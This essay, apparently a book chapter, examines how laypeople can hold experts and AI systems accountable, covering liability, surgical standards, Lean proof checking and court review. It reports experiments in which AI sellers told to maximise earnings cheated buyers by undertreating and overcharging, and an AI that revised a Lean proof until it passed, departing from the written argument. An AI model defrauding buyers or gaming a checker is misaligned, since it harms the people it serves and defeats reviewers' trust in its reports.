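Liability is a way of judging results, since it doesn't matter why the seller failed. But in the laboratory nobody had to prove a failure, because the rules prevented it and the right treatment always worked. A court that made surgeons pay for every bile leak would punish good surgeons along with bad ones, and to make them pay only for careless leaks it would have to judge their reasons.

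Liability has drawbacks even in theory. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023) analyse a market in which solving major problems costs some experts more than others. With liability alone, some major problems remain unsolved. Adding verifiability leads experts to use costly treatments on some minor problems.

### Buying from an AI expert

Economists have begun to run the same market with AI systems as sellers. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had people buy from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that he had told to maximise its owner's earnings. With neither rule in force, 44% to 50% of buyers accepted, depending on the version, compared with 66% when the sellers were human. The buyers' suspicion was justified, since the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price, while only 15% to 20% of the human sellers overcharged.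 Under liability, about 78% of buyers accepted whether the seller was a person or an AI.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Many chose to have it maximise the joint gains of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goal, they bought from these sellers in large numbers, and the market did very well even without rules. Buyers had to be sure that the AI really had the displayed goal, as it did in the experiment, but they didn't have to follow any reasoning or wait for any result.

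A buyer could also have an AI do the judging. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put copies of GPT-5.1 on both sides of the market for 16 rounds. Sellers instructed to maximise their own earnings intended to undertreat nearly every serious problem. The AI buyers mostly looked at prices. Almost none bought at first, but almost all did from the fourth round, when prices had fallen, and they kept buying from sellers who cheated them.

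These buyers earned less when they could recognise the sellers. A group of four earned $55 over the whole game with recognition and $160 when sellers were anonymous, compared with $102 for staying out. When sellers had no stated goal, recognition helped, and buyers earned $184 with it and $103 without it. Newer models may be shrewder buyers than GPT-5.1, but an agent that knows plenty about medicine and economics can still judge results poorly if it doesn't ask what the seller stands to gain.

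### Voters and sharks

Voters also have trouble tracing results to the agent. In July 1916, sharks killed four people near the New Jersey shore, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced Wilson's vote share by about three percentage points in the state's beach counties. Because no president controls shark attacks, they took this as evidence that voters punish whoever is in office when life gets worse, which is the behaviour Guerrero fears.

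Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), collected every fatal shark attack in American history and county election results from 1872 to 2012. They found little evidence that the attacks hurt the president's party. The effect that Achen and Bartels had reported in New Jersey became smaller and less certain when Fowler and Hall analysed the data in other reasonable ways. They also found the same pattern in elections without shark attacks, often enough to suggest that the original finding could be chance. Achen and Bartels defended their result in a reply, but the wider record makes it hard to conclude much from one election in one state.

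Even if voters sometimes punish officials for bad luck, this weakens accountability without abolishing it. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of good officials and 30% of bad ones, and a disaster then makes the evaluator throw out a tenth of those they would have kept, regardless of merit. They now accept 81% of the good and 27% of the bad, so their discrimination, the difference between the two rates, falls from 0.6 to 0.54. The more serious worry is that a disaster, like a shared advertisement, pushes all voters the same way, which could undermine Aristotle's hope that many people will judge well together.

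### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Several philosophers have argued that good results are enough to justify using AI systems that nobody can explain. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case before replying to it. Alex London points out that medicine has often relied on treatments without knowing why they worked, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can leave diseases undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a dose that a reliable system recommends. They count a system as reliable only if experts judge that it uses sensible evidence, so a program that claimed to detect criminals from their faces would fail however well it scored. Maya Krishnan adds that people can find discrimination by examining a system's results, without seeing inside it.

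Buijsman compares this view with the philosopher John Rawls's account of criminal trials. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and an individual verdict is justified because the court followed the procedure. Someone could defend the surgeon's AI system in the same way. If following its advice to stop leaves patients better off on average, the salesman has no grounds for complaint, even if the advice was wrong for him.

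Buijsman's main reply is that the accuracy of a system can differ from the accuracy of the decisions made with it, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. He cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

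People can also rely on a system too much. In another study he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time on each decision, apparently because they trusted the system.

He also argues that results improve over time only if people can correct mistakes. Someone contesting a decision may accept all the facts but object to the reasoning, which they can't do if nobody knows what the reasoning was. When Tesla's software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, it was easy to guess what had gone wrong. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose and therefore harder to fix.

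This evidence is a good reason not to assume that an accurate system leads to good decisions, but a weaker reason to demand explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual methods of explaining a system's output have done little to help people know when to rely on it, although a few explanations designed to make checking easier have helped. He also concedes that people who care only about results have no grounds to object to an opaque system that leads to better results despite these problems. But he thinks people are also owed some control over decisions that affect them.

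His argument also shows that the salesman should ask both how often the system is right in cases like his and whether such patients do better when surgeons use it than when they don't. Answering the second question would require comparing similar groups of patients, which a hospital could do but he could not.

Buijsman would prefer to give such systems a different job. He describes one that helps doctors with possible cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would narrow them down, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctors, who can then explain it by pointing to the tests. A system in the operating theatre could likewise show the surgeon which part of the picture was unclear and suggest another scan. If the duct still didn't show up, she would have a reason for stopping that she could give the salesman and another surgeon could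 check.

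## Can public standards stand in for a competent evaluator?

A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions should meet a written standard before she cuts anything that might be a bile duct. She has to clear away the fat and scar tissue, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and see two, and only two, structures running into the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. If she can't get it, she should switch to a safer approach, such as leaving part of the gallbladder behind.

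The salesman can use this test without following his surgeon's reasoning. He can check her operating note to see whether she got the critical view and, if she didn't, whether she changed her plan. The test is a public standard, a rule fixed in advance that anyone can compare with what an agent did. He would still need a surgeon to tell him whether a photograph from the operation shows two structures or three, but he has much less to take on trust.

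### Medicine by majority vote

Plato's *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925) describes a city that relies entirely on such standards. The main speaker, a visitor called the Stranger, imagines that the citizens have had enough of captains who abandon passengers and doctors who take bribes to kill their patients. They take control in four steps:

1. An assembly votes on how to steer ships and treat the sick, and writes its decisions down as permanent rules. Anyone may speak, whether or not they know anything about ships or diseases.
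2. Each year a lottery picks officials to command the ships and treat the patients according to the rules.
3. When the year ends, a court, also picked by lot, examines these officials. Anyone may accuse them of departing from the rules.
4. Anyone who investigates medicine or navigation beyond the rules can face trial for corrupting the young, as Socrates did.

Every juror in this city can judge whether a treatment followed the written rules, because the comparison takes no medical knowledge. The jurors might detect every breach, yet the young man listening to the Stranger says that all the arts would be ruined and could never recover. An evaluator can therefore be excellent at identifying who followed the rules without helping the patients.

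The Stranger then considers an official who lacks expert knowledge and ignores the rules for money or to do someone a favour. Both speakers agree that this is worse. The Stranger now describes the laws more generously, as the product of long experience and careful advice, so an ignorant person who breaks them will usually do more harm than the laws would. A ruler with real knowledge would rightly depart from his own written rules when he saw something better. But cities don't produce such rulers the way a hive produces its queen, so the second-best course is to forbid anyone to break the laws.

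Whether people should follow rules or use their own judgement depends on how many of them are experts. Suppose, for illustration, that experts who use their own judgement get 95% of cases right, charlatans who use theirs get 40% right, and both get 80% right by following the rules. Letting everyone use their own judgement is then better only if more than about 73% of them are experts. Plato thought hardly any rulers were experts. The share among surgeons is surely much higher, which is a good reason to let them depart from a protocol when they can explain why.

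The city's worst mistake is banning investigation, and people can have written rules without such a ban. Surgeons proposed the critical view of safety in the 1990s, after keyhole surgery had led to more bile duct injuries.

### Do we want reasons at all?

Plato treats rules as a poor substitute for an expert's knowledge. O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, argues that people who question an agent often aren't asking for reasons. She distinguishes reasons, which favour or oppose an action and can be weighed against each other, from what she calls practical standards, which are things an agent must do to perform the action at all. Someone making tea, for example, doesn't weigh boiling the water against fetching the teapot, because she has to do both.

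In one of her examples, Sorin tells Sada at a bus stop that he is taking the 78 to town, and then starts to board the 550. Sada asks, "Don't you need to get on the 78?" She is pointing out that he is failing to do what he said he was doing, not asking whether he has good reason to go to town.

In another example, Sally is typing late at night and tells a friend that she must make a syllabus for a class the next morning. The friend objects that a syllabus takes days, and Sally replies that she has an old one to rework. The friend has challenged her and she has defended herself, but neither has mentioned a reason for having a syllabus. O'Brien thinks people can usually answer such challenges because doing something intentionally requires knowing how to do it, and therefore knowing the standards you are trying to meet.

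The friend could also ask whether a good night's sleep matters more. Sally might reply that she is the instructor and has no choice, which O'Brien reads as a refusal to weigh the matter at all. Or she might say that she would be embarrassed to arrive without a syllabus, and O'Brien concedes that this answer gives reasons. O'Brien concludes that agents can be answerable without reasons, but she does not conclude that reasons never matter.

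The salesman's first question, "Weren't you going to take the whole thing out?", is much like Sada's. To ask it, he only needs to know what the surgeon set out to do. But O'Brien's practical standards are what a competent person knows in knowing how to do something, not public rules. Sada can apply them to Sorin only because buses have numbers on the front. The salesman knows almost none of the standards for operating on a gallbladder. Unlike most of them, the critical view of safety is short enough for a patient to ask about.

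Deciding to stop also meant weighing a likely bile leak against a small chance of a severed duct. That makes it more like Sally's choice between sleep and the syllabus, where O'Brien admits that reasons matter.

### Good reasons that moved nobody

Another proposal still requires reasons, but they need not be the agent's own. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) applies it to AI systems that nobody can explain. The paper criticises tools that approximate such a system with a simple model after it has made a decision. If a bank's system refuses Steve a loan, one of these tools might report that he would have got it with a higher income. The simple model is like a straight line that touches a curve at one point, and Stacey's application, at another point on the curve, would need a different line. The tool's report is therefore a rationalisation, although it is presented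 as the system's motivating reason.

Babic and his co-authors think we should ask instead for a reason that justifies the decision, as appeal courts do. An American appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons contain legal errors. She doesn't usually ask what really moved him, even if she suspects he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor.

Their main example is Tom, whom an automated system has placed low in a queue for kidneys. A justification would cite how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how many years of life it would add, and the principle that race must not count. To show that some results cannot be justified, they imagine a queue in which the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black,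 is number 57.

An evaluator can see that this ordering calls for an answer without opening the system. Babic and colleagues allow that a random draw might be a defence, at least in some settings. An evaluator with a calculator could test that defence, since a fair shuffle would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts. Most people can also weigh age against need, so the competence gap is small. The proposal works less well for the surgeon, because the salesman can't judge if a hidden duct justifies stopping, whether or not it was her real reason.

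They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system without understanding it, but one of their own examples raises a difficulty. They imagine a system for allocating organs that is simple, fair and fully transparent, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always make people trust it. But if nobody could see inside the system, the driver's age and health might still justify his place in the queue, and a reviewer who looked only at that justification would never find out about the penalty.

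Motivating reasons therefore matter because the same process will decide the next case. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception, saying an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Reviewers might still find out about the car from the system's results, as Krishnan suggests for discrimination, but then they would not be relying on its justifications.

### Judges and boardrooms

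Few American judges have run a company, so they face a competence gap when shareholders sue directors over a decision that lost money. Under the business judgment rule, they mostly decline to say whether the decision was right. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. To overcome this presumption, a shareholder has to show something like a conflict of interest or a failure to find out the basic facts.

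In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that it was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights. Every other major-league team played at night. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The Illinois court dismissed the case without deciding whether he was right, because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

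In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves before agreeing to sell the company. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without a valuation study and without reading the agreement. The price was almost 50% above the market price, and the court did not find it too low.

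It is much easier for judges to tell whether directors read a report than to value a company. The rule also protects directors from being judged in hindsight, when almost any failed venture looks foolish. Directors who expected to be held liable for every failure would avoid worthwhile risks.

But careless directors can learn to hold the right meetings. After *Van Gorkom*, boards routinely paid investment banks for a written opinion that a price was fair. If careful boards always follow the proper steps and 80% of careless ones do too, a judge who checks only the steps has a discrimination of 0.2. This is tolerable in company law because judges aren't the only evaluators. Shareholders can watch the share price, vote against the directors or sell. A patient who can check only that the surgeon completed her forms has fewer alternatives.

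### Checking a rule that nobody can see

A judge can read the minutes of a board meeting. When a computer makes the decision, the nearest equivalent is its code, which the organisation may want to keep secret so that people can't game it. Publishing the code wouldn't prove that the computer ran that version.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, show how cryptography can help. They want people to be able to verify what they call procedural regularity, which roughly means that the organisation fixed its rule beforehand and applied the same rule to everybody. For Tom's kidney queue it could work like this:

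1. Before it looks at any patient, the agency turns its rule into a short string of characters and publishes the string. This is a *cryptographic commitment*, and it works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from the string, and the agency can't later produce a different rule that fits it.
2. The agency does the same with each patient's data. If the rule involves chance, it combines its own sealed random numbers with some from a public source, so that it can't choose numbers that favour a friend.
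3. It runs the rule, tells Tom the result and gives him a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a piece of data showing that the sealed rule, applied to Tom's sealed data, gives that result, and it reveals nothing else.
4. Tom, or anyone else, runs a program that checks the proof against the published strings.
5. If a court wants to know whether the rule is lawful, the agency opens the envelope for the judge, who can be sure that this is the rule that ranked Tom.

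A calculation can be checked without seeing the numbers, as a simpler scheme than the ones Kroll and colleagues discuss shows. With some commitments, multiplying the codes for two sealed numbers gives a code for their sum. Suppose the agency's secret rule awards 5 points for each year of waiting and 2 for each level of urgency, and the agency has published codes *A* and *B* for the sealed numbers 5 and 2. Tom has waited three years and is at urgency level 4. The agency tells him that his score is 23.

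Tom multiplies three copies of *A* and four copies of *B*. The result, *A*³*B*⁴, has to be a code for 3 × 5 + 4 × 2, and the agency can't change that. The agency gives him a key that opens only this combined code, and he confirms that it contains 23. He now knows that the sealed points produced his score, although he doesn't know what they are.

This simple scheme leaks information. Another patient, who has waited two years at urgency level 1, gets a score of 12. If the two patients share their details, they can solve a pair of equations and find the 5 and the 2. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this because they can show, for example, that Tom's score was below the cut-off without revealing the score.

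Tom needs no medical knowledge for any of this, only a program he trusts. But he learns only that the agency followed its rule, not whether the rule is good. A sealed rule that penalised owners of red sports cars would pass every check as long as the agency applied it consistently. Somebody has to unseal the rule and judge it, but only once, not for every patient.

### Arguments that nobody has to follow

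Tom can check how the agency reached its decision but not whether the decision was right. In mathematics, a person who can't follow an argument can check that its conclusion is true.

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. It reduces each proof to a long chain of elementary steps, which a small program called the kernel checks. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, under a fixed list of rules, from the axioms or earlier steps. It rejects an invalid step whether the step is a lie or an honest mistake, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof. Users have to trust the kernel, so programmers keep it small enough for others to inspect.

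In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, produced by its AI system, that a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered whether this was possible for about 90 years. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours and sent each other 2.7 million messages. Putting the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

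Hardly anyone could judge this argument by reading it. But The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. On whether the theorem follows from the axioms, an insurance salesman who runs the check on his laptop has a discrimination very close to 1, far higher than that of any other evaluator described so far, including the expert surgeon.

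### What the kernel can't tell you

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem people care about. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* formally states the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It accepts a solution only if the proof has no gaps and uses no axioms beyond three standard ones, and a layperson can check both by running a command. But it says that its statements of two of the problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, are incomplete and not valid targets. The kernel would still accept a proof of an incomplete statement.

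Someone competent therefore has to compare the formal statement with the real question. The Clay Institute states the Navier–Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof. In both, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone interested in a fluid with no outside force would have to notice this difference, because the kernel would not detect it. Still, reading a statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading a paper of more than 120 pages.

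The check also doesn't show that the paper's own argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They claimed, correctly, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but gave a bad proof that factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write their argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the successful check did not show that their own proof was valid.

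They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper bounds the solution of an equation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The nearest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on the pressure by a different method. They accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the paper is wrong.

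Their explanation is that the AI keeps revising its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and nothing checks that the proof still follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI has an incentive to find another argument. The Lean proof is then a justification that needn't have guided anyone, like the surgeon's story about the duct if she had really stopped to catch a flight. This matters to a mathematician who wants to borrow the method, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Babic and colleagues' argument fits the second case perfectly.

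Checking the proof also doesn't establish why anyone looked for it or who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. He said that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen any of that work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying question as whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries.

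These questions are about OpenAI's conduct, and the people asking them want an account in the ordinary sense, which even a perfect proof of the theorem can't provide. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, but that doesn't settle who found what. Mathematicians still convene expert committees to examine some AI results.

### When the rules run out

The kernel's rules cover every case it checks, but most other standards face cases that their rules don't cover. For example, a patient may have an extra duct, so that a surgeon who has cleared everything properly sees three structures instead of two. Somebody then has to decide what the test was for, and a juror who knows only the written rule can't do that.

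Lawyers have long dealt with this problem. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that rules are always incomplete, so legal systems rely on courts and other institutions to apply them to new circumstances. Legal systems can therefore adapt, but only with skilled interpreters. They also adapt late, which lawyers call the "pacing problem", and Kolt and colleagues expect it to recur with AI.

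People also need competence to write the standard. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes software that translates a statute's requirements into formal constraints and checks officials' explanations against them. A woman denied benefits might learn in seconds that her letter left out something the law requires. But whoever translated the statute decided what it means, and Bastounis and colleagues' examples show how easily a translation can depart from the original meaning. They argue that resolving every ambiguity in a text can be harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do in all cases.

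Public standards let competent people do this work only once, openly and before any dispute, so that others can object. If a few experts have agreed on a good test and someone honest records the results, 1,000 patients can find out whether their surgeons were careful without each needing an expert who follows the surgeon's reasoning.

That advantage can disappear if agents learn to meet the test without doing what it was meant to encourage, as charities did when donors rated them by their overheads. Suppose 95% of careful surgeons record a critical view of safety and only 35% of careless ones do, a discrimination of 0.6. The hospital then pays a bonus for every recorded view, and careless surgeons learn which camera angle looks convincing. If 85% of them now record one, discrimination falls to 0.1, though the test is the same. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI developers have a similar incentive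 to game benchmarks of legal compliance. With a Lean proof, agents can game little except the statement being proved, because meeting the standard is the whole aim.

### Holding AI to legal reasons

Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, as the law often requires of officials. They think this could help keep advanced systems safe where people can no longer oversee each action directly. American agencies already face a similar requirement. They know more than the judges who review them, and whether their decisions are lawful depends on the reasons they give.

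An agency does this by compiling a record of the information, alternatives and reasons it considered. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI decisions will need a new kind of record, because the system's reasons, if it has any, lie in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet interpret. Kolt and colleagues agree that today's methods, such as reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, often misrepresent how the model reached its output. So for now the proposal mostly offers justifying reasons, with all the limits they had in the case of Tom's kidney queue.

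A stated reason gives people something to check later decisions against. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that says it treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that this has led to a racial imbalance, and quietly switches to treating the poorest first. The totals by race might then look fair, but anyone who remembered the original reason could ask why it had changed. An AI system that gave a reason for each of its thousands of decisions would allow thousands of such comparisons, many of which would need no expertise.

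Judging whether a single legal justification is valid is much harder, because no kernel can check it. The requirement would still rule out some conduct, since nobody can write a respectable legal defence of stealing a customer's savings. Kolt and colleagues accordingly describe obedience to law as a lower bound on how AI systems should behave. But on most disputed questions a skilled lawyer can write a plausible opinion for either side, and a reviewer who finds both equally convincing can only guess which is right. An AI system that reasons better than its reviewers could presumably write plausible opinions for either side every time.

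## Can reviewers with more expertise judge for everyone else?

A reviewer who finds two legal opinions equally convincing can ask a better lawyer which one is right. Similarly, the insurance salesman could send the recording of his operation to three experienced gallbladder surgeons who have never met his own surgeon, and ask whether they would have stopped where she did. They can look for the duct themselves. If she stopped because the tissue felt wrong, they may recognise on the screen what she could never have explained to him.

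The three reviewers know nearly as much as the surgeon they are judging. But the salesman can't follow their reasons or hers, so he has to decide whether to believe them.

### Colleagues or voters

In 1940 and 1941 the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer argued about whether civil servants should answer to their fellow experts or to elected outsiders. Kettl (2009), in *Administrative Accountability and the Rule of Law*, traces Friedrich's side to John Gaus. Gaus had pointed out in 1936 that neither voters nor legislators can say in concrete detail what they want an agency to do, so officials have to use their own judgement. He thought a democracy must rely on officials' professional norms to guide that judgement.

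In *Public Policy and the Nature of Administrative Responsibility* (1940), Friedrich said that a policy is irresponsible if it ignores existing knowledge of the technical problem or the preferences of the community. He thought only people in the same field could reliably detect the first failure, so he wanted officials to answer to them. In a hostile account, *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"*, Turner (2023) quotes him on technical work such as collecting revenue: "All the people want is 'good' execution of the task." Turner objects that it is unclear how the people would recognise good execution.

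Finer replied that responsibility means X is accountable for Y to Z, and that an official's own sense of duty leaves out Z. He expected officials to abuse their power sooner or later if nobody outside could punish them. He wrote that elected representatives should decide what officials do "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible".

Friedrich's own record gave his critics some grounds for attack. In the early 1930s he had predicted that Germany would remain a constitutional democracy with its professional civil service as the backbone. In 1937 he admitted that the Nazis had made him look like a fool, though he still expected to be right in the long run. Most German civil servants had gone on working under Hitler.

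In the model of costs and penalties, Friedrich and Finer each seem to have had half of a working system. An agent acts well when the evaluator's discrimination, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the cost of acting well. Suppose that cost is 20 for an official. His colleagues have a discrimination of 0.6, but they can only think less of him, a penalty of 10, so they give him an incentive of 6. Voters can end his career, a penalty of 100, but their discrimination is only 0.1, so they give him an incentive of 10. Neither is enough. If the colleagues judge and the voters punish, the incentive is 60, which is enough.

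### Acting on someone else's behalf

For that to work, somebody has to report the experts' verdict to the people with the power to punish. Jennifer Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an Unequal World*, calls a related arrangement "surrogate accountability". A surrogate does one or more of three tasks on behalf of the people an agent should answer to: setting the standard, finding out whether the agent met it, and imposing a sanction. She thinks sanctioning is the most important.

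Rubenstein was writing about people who are too weak to punish the organisations that affect them. Workers in a garment factory may know that the fire doors are locked, but they can't make the owner unlock them. Shoppers abroad who boycott the brand are acting as the workers' surrogates. The salesman has the opposite problem, because he can complain, sue or find another surgeon but doesn't know whether he should. He needs a surrogate only to get information, and has no reason to hand over the power to sanction as well.

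Rubenstein treats surrogates as second best because they usually don't answer to the people they act for. Scanlon's trustee, who objects on behalf of people who can't assess a justification, is imaginary and so has no conflicts of interest, but a real surrogate might be influenced by money or by a friend on the hospital board.

### When doctors judge doctors

English courts have relied on expert reviewers in medical negligence cases since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, who had depression, received electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Some doctors routinely gave relaxants, while others avoided them because the drugs carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that work accepts as proper,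 even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

This test would protect the salesman's surgeon if other surgeons testified that they too would have stopped, even if her reason was the feel of the tissue. It therefore protects the trained judgement that Nguyen worries will be lost when experts have to justify themselves to outsiders. But it also protects a careless practice if enough respectable doctors share it.

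The House of Lords dealt with that weakness in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, twice had serious trouble breathing in a London hospital in 1984. A nurse called for a doctor each time, but none came. Patrick later stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come, but the doctor said her absence made no difference because she would not have put a tube into his windpipe. The case therefore depended on whether not inserting the tube would have been negligent.

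The experts disagreed. The trial judge said that, as a layman, he was attracted by the argument for the tube, but he didn't think he was entitled to prefer it. The Lords upheld his decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a judge must be satisfied that the experts have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He added that, in rare cases, a judge can reject a professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. The opinion against the tube met this standard because inserting one has dangers of its own and the boy had seemed well between the two episodes.

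One of Lord Browne-Wilkinson's examples of an indefensible practice came from Hong Kong, where mortgage lenders' solicitors commonly handed over the loan in return for a promise from the other side's solicitor to send the documents later. In one case, the other side's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held in 1984 that the lender's solicitors had been negligent, even though nearly everyone in the profession did the same. The judges needed no special knowledge of Hong Kong property practice to see the obvious risk and an easy way to avoid it.

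A lay judge can therefore catch experts who have ignored an obvious danger or who offer habit as a reason, but she is much less likely to catch experts who reason carefully from a false belief about how often ducts get severed. The test also brings back some of the pressure to have reasons outsiders can follow, since surgeons who would have stopped because of how the tissue felt now have to explain why that was sensible.

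The UK Supreme Court later stopped leaving it to doctors to decide which risks to disclose. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman of small stature that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, and the baby was born with serious disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable patient in that position would think significant, whatever other doctors usually disclose. The salesman, for instance, knows better than any surgeon how much two weeks with a drain matters to him.

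### Judges and leaded petrol

American judges faced the same choice about a whole agency in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and manufacturers of lead additives sued. The evidence that lead from exhausts harmed people was suggestive but inconclusive. A divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order, but two judges in the majority disagreed about what their review had involved.

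Judge David Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to insist on good procedure, requiring agencies to disclose their evidence and answer their critics so that scientists and the public could examine the reasoning. Judges would enforce the procedure and leave the science to people who could assess it.

Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given agencies such wide powers on the understanding that courts would check how those powers were used. Judges had to learn enough of the technical background to do this, though they didn't have to become experts. "Better no judicial review at all than a charade," he wrote, because a charade would give the agency a court's approval without a court having examined anything. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* notes that the court's main opinion also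 required judges to understand enough of the problem to do their job, and then to ask only whether the agency had a rational basis.

The weakness of Bazelon's approach is that an agency can answer every critic politely without changing its mind, much as the directors learned to hold the right meetings. Under Leventhal's approach, a judge may become confident without having read enough to be right. Leventhal proposed elsewhere that appeal courts have their own scientific aides. Congress could have paid for them, but judges would then have depended on the aides.

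In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court mostly ruled out Bazelon's approach. It reversed one of his decisions and held that courts generally can't require more procedure than Congress has. But courts may still examine an agency's record and reasons. In *State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had scrapped a rule requiring either airbags or automatic seat belts, saying that drivers would detach the belts. The Court found that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, an omission a judge can notice without knowing engineering.

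In the same year, the Court told judges to be especially deferential to an agency's predictions in areas of scientific uncertainty. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly told his colleagues during the *Chevron* case in 1984, "when I get so confused, I go with the agency." *Chevron* became the precedent for accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

Since then the Court has moved some decisions away from the agencies but left others with them:

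- *Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies on facts.
- *Seven County* (2025) told courts to defer to agencies about how much detail an environmental study needs.
- *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

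Today, a judge reviewing a limit on lead would therefore decide independently what the statute means by a danger to health, but defer to the agency on the toxicology unless its reasoning was plainly defective. *Slaughter* moves American government towards Finer's view, since agency heads now answer more directly to an elected outsider. It also makes it easier to fire a commissioner who reports an unwelcome finding, so the public has less reason to treat her as an independent reviewer.

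Reviewing an agency through its record is also slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of a recent change to the American limit on fine soot in the air. Changing that one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

### What the salesman must still judge

The salesman doesn't have to judge the surgery if he relies on reviewers, but he does have to judge whether they are independent, competent and honest.

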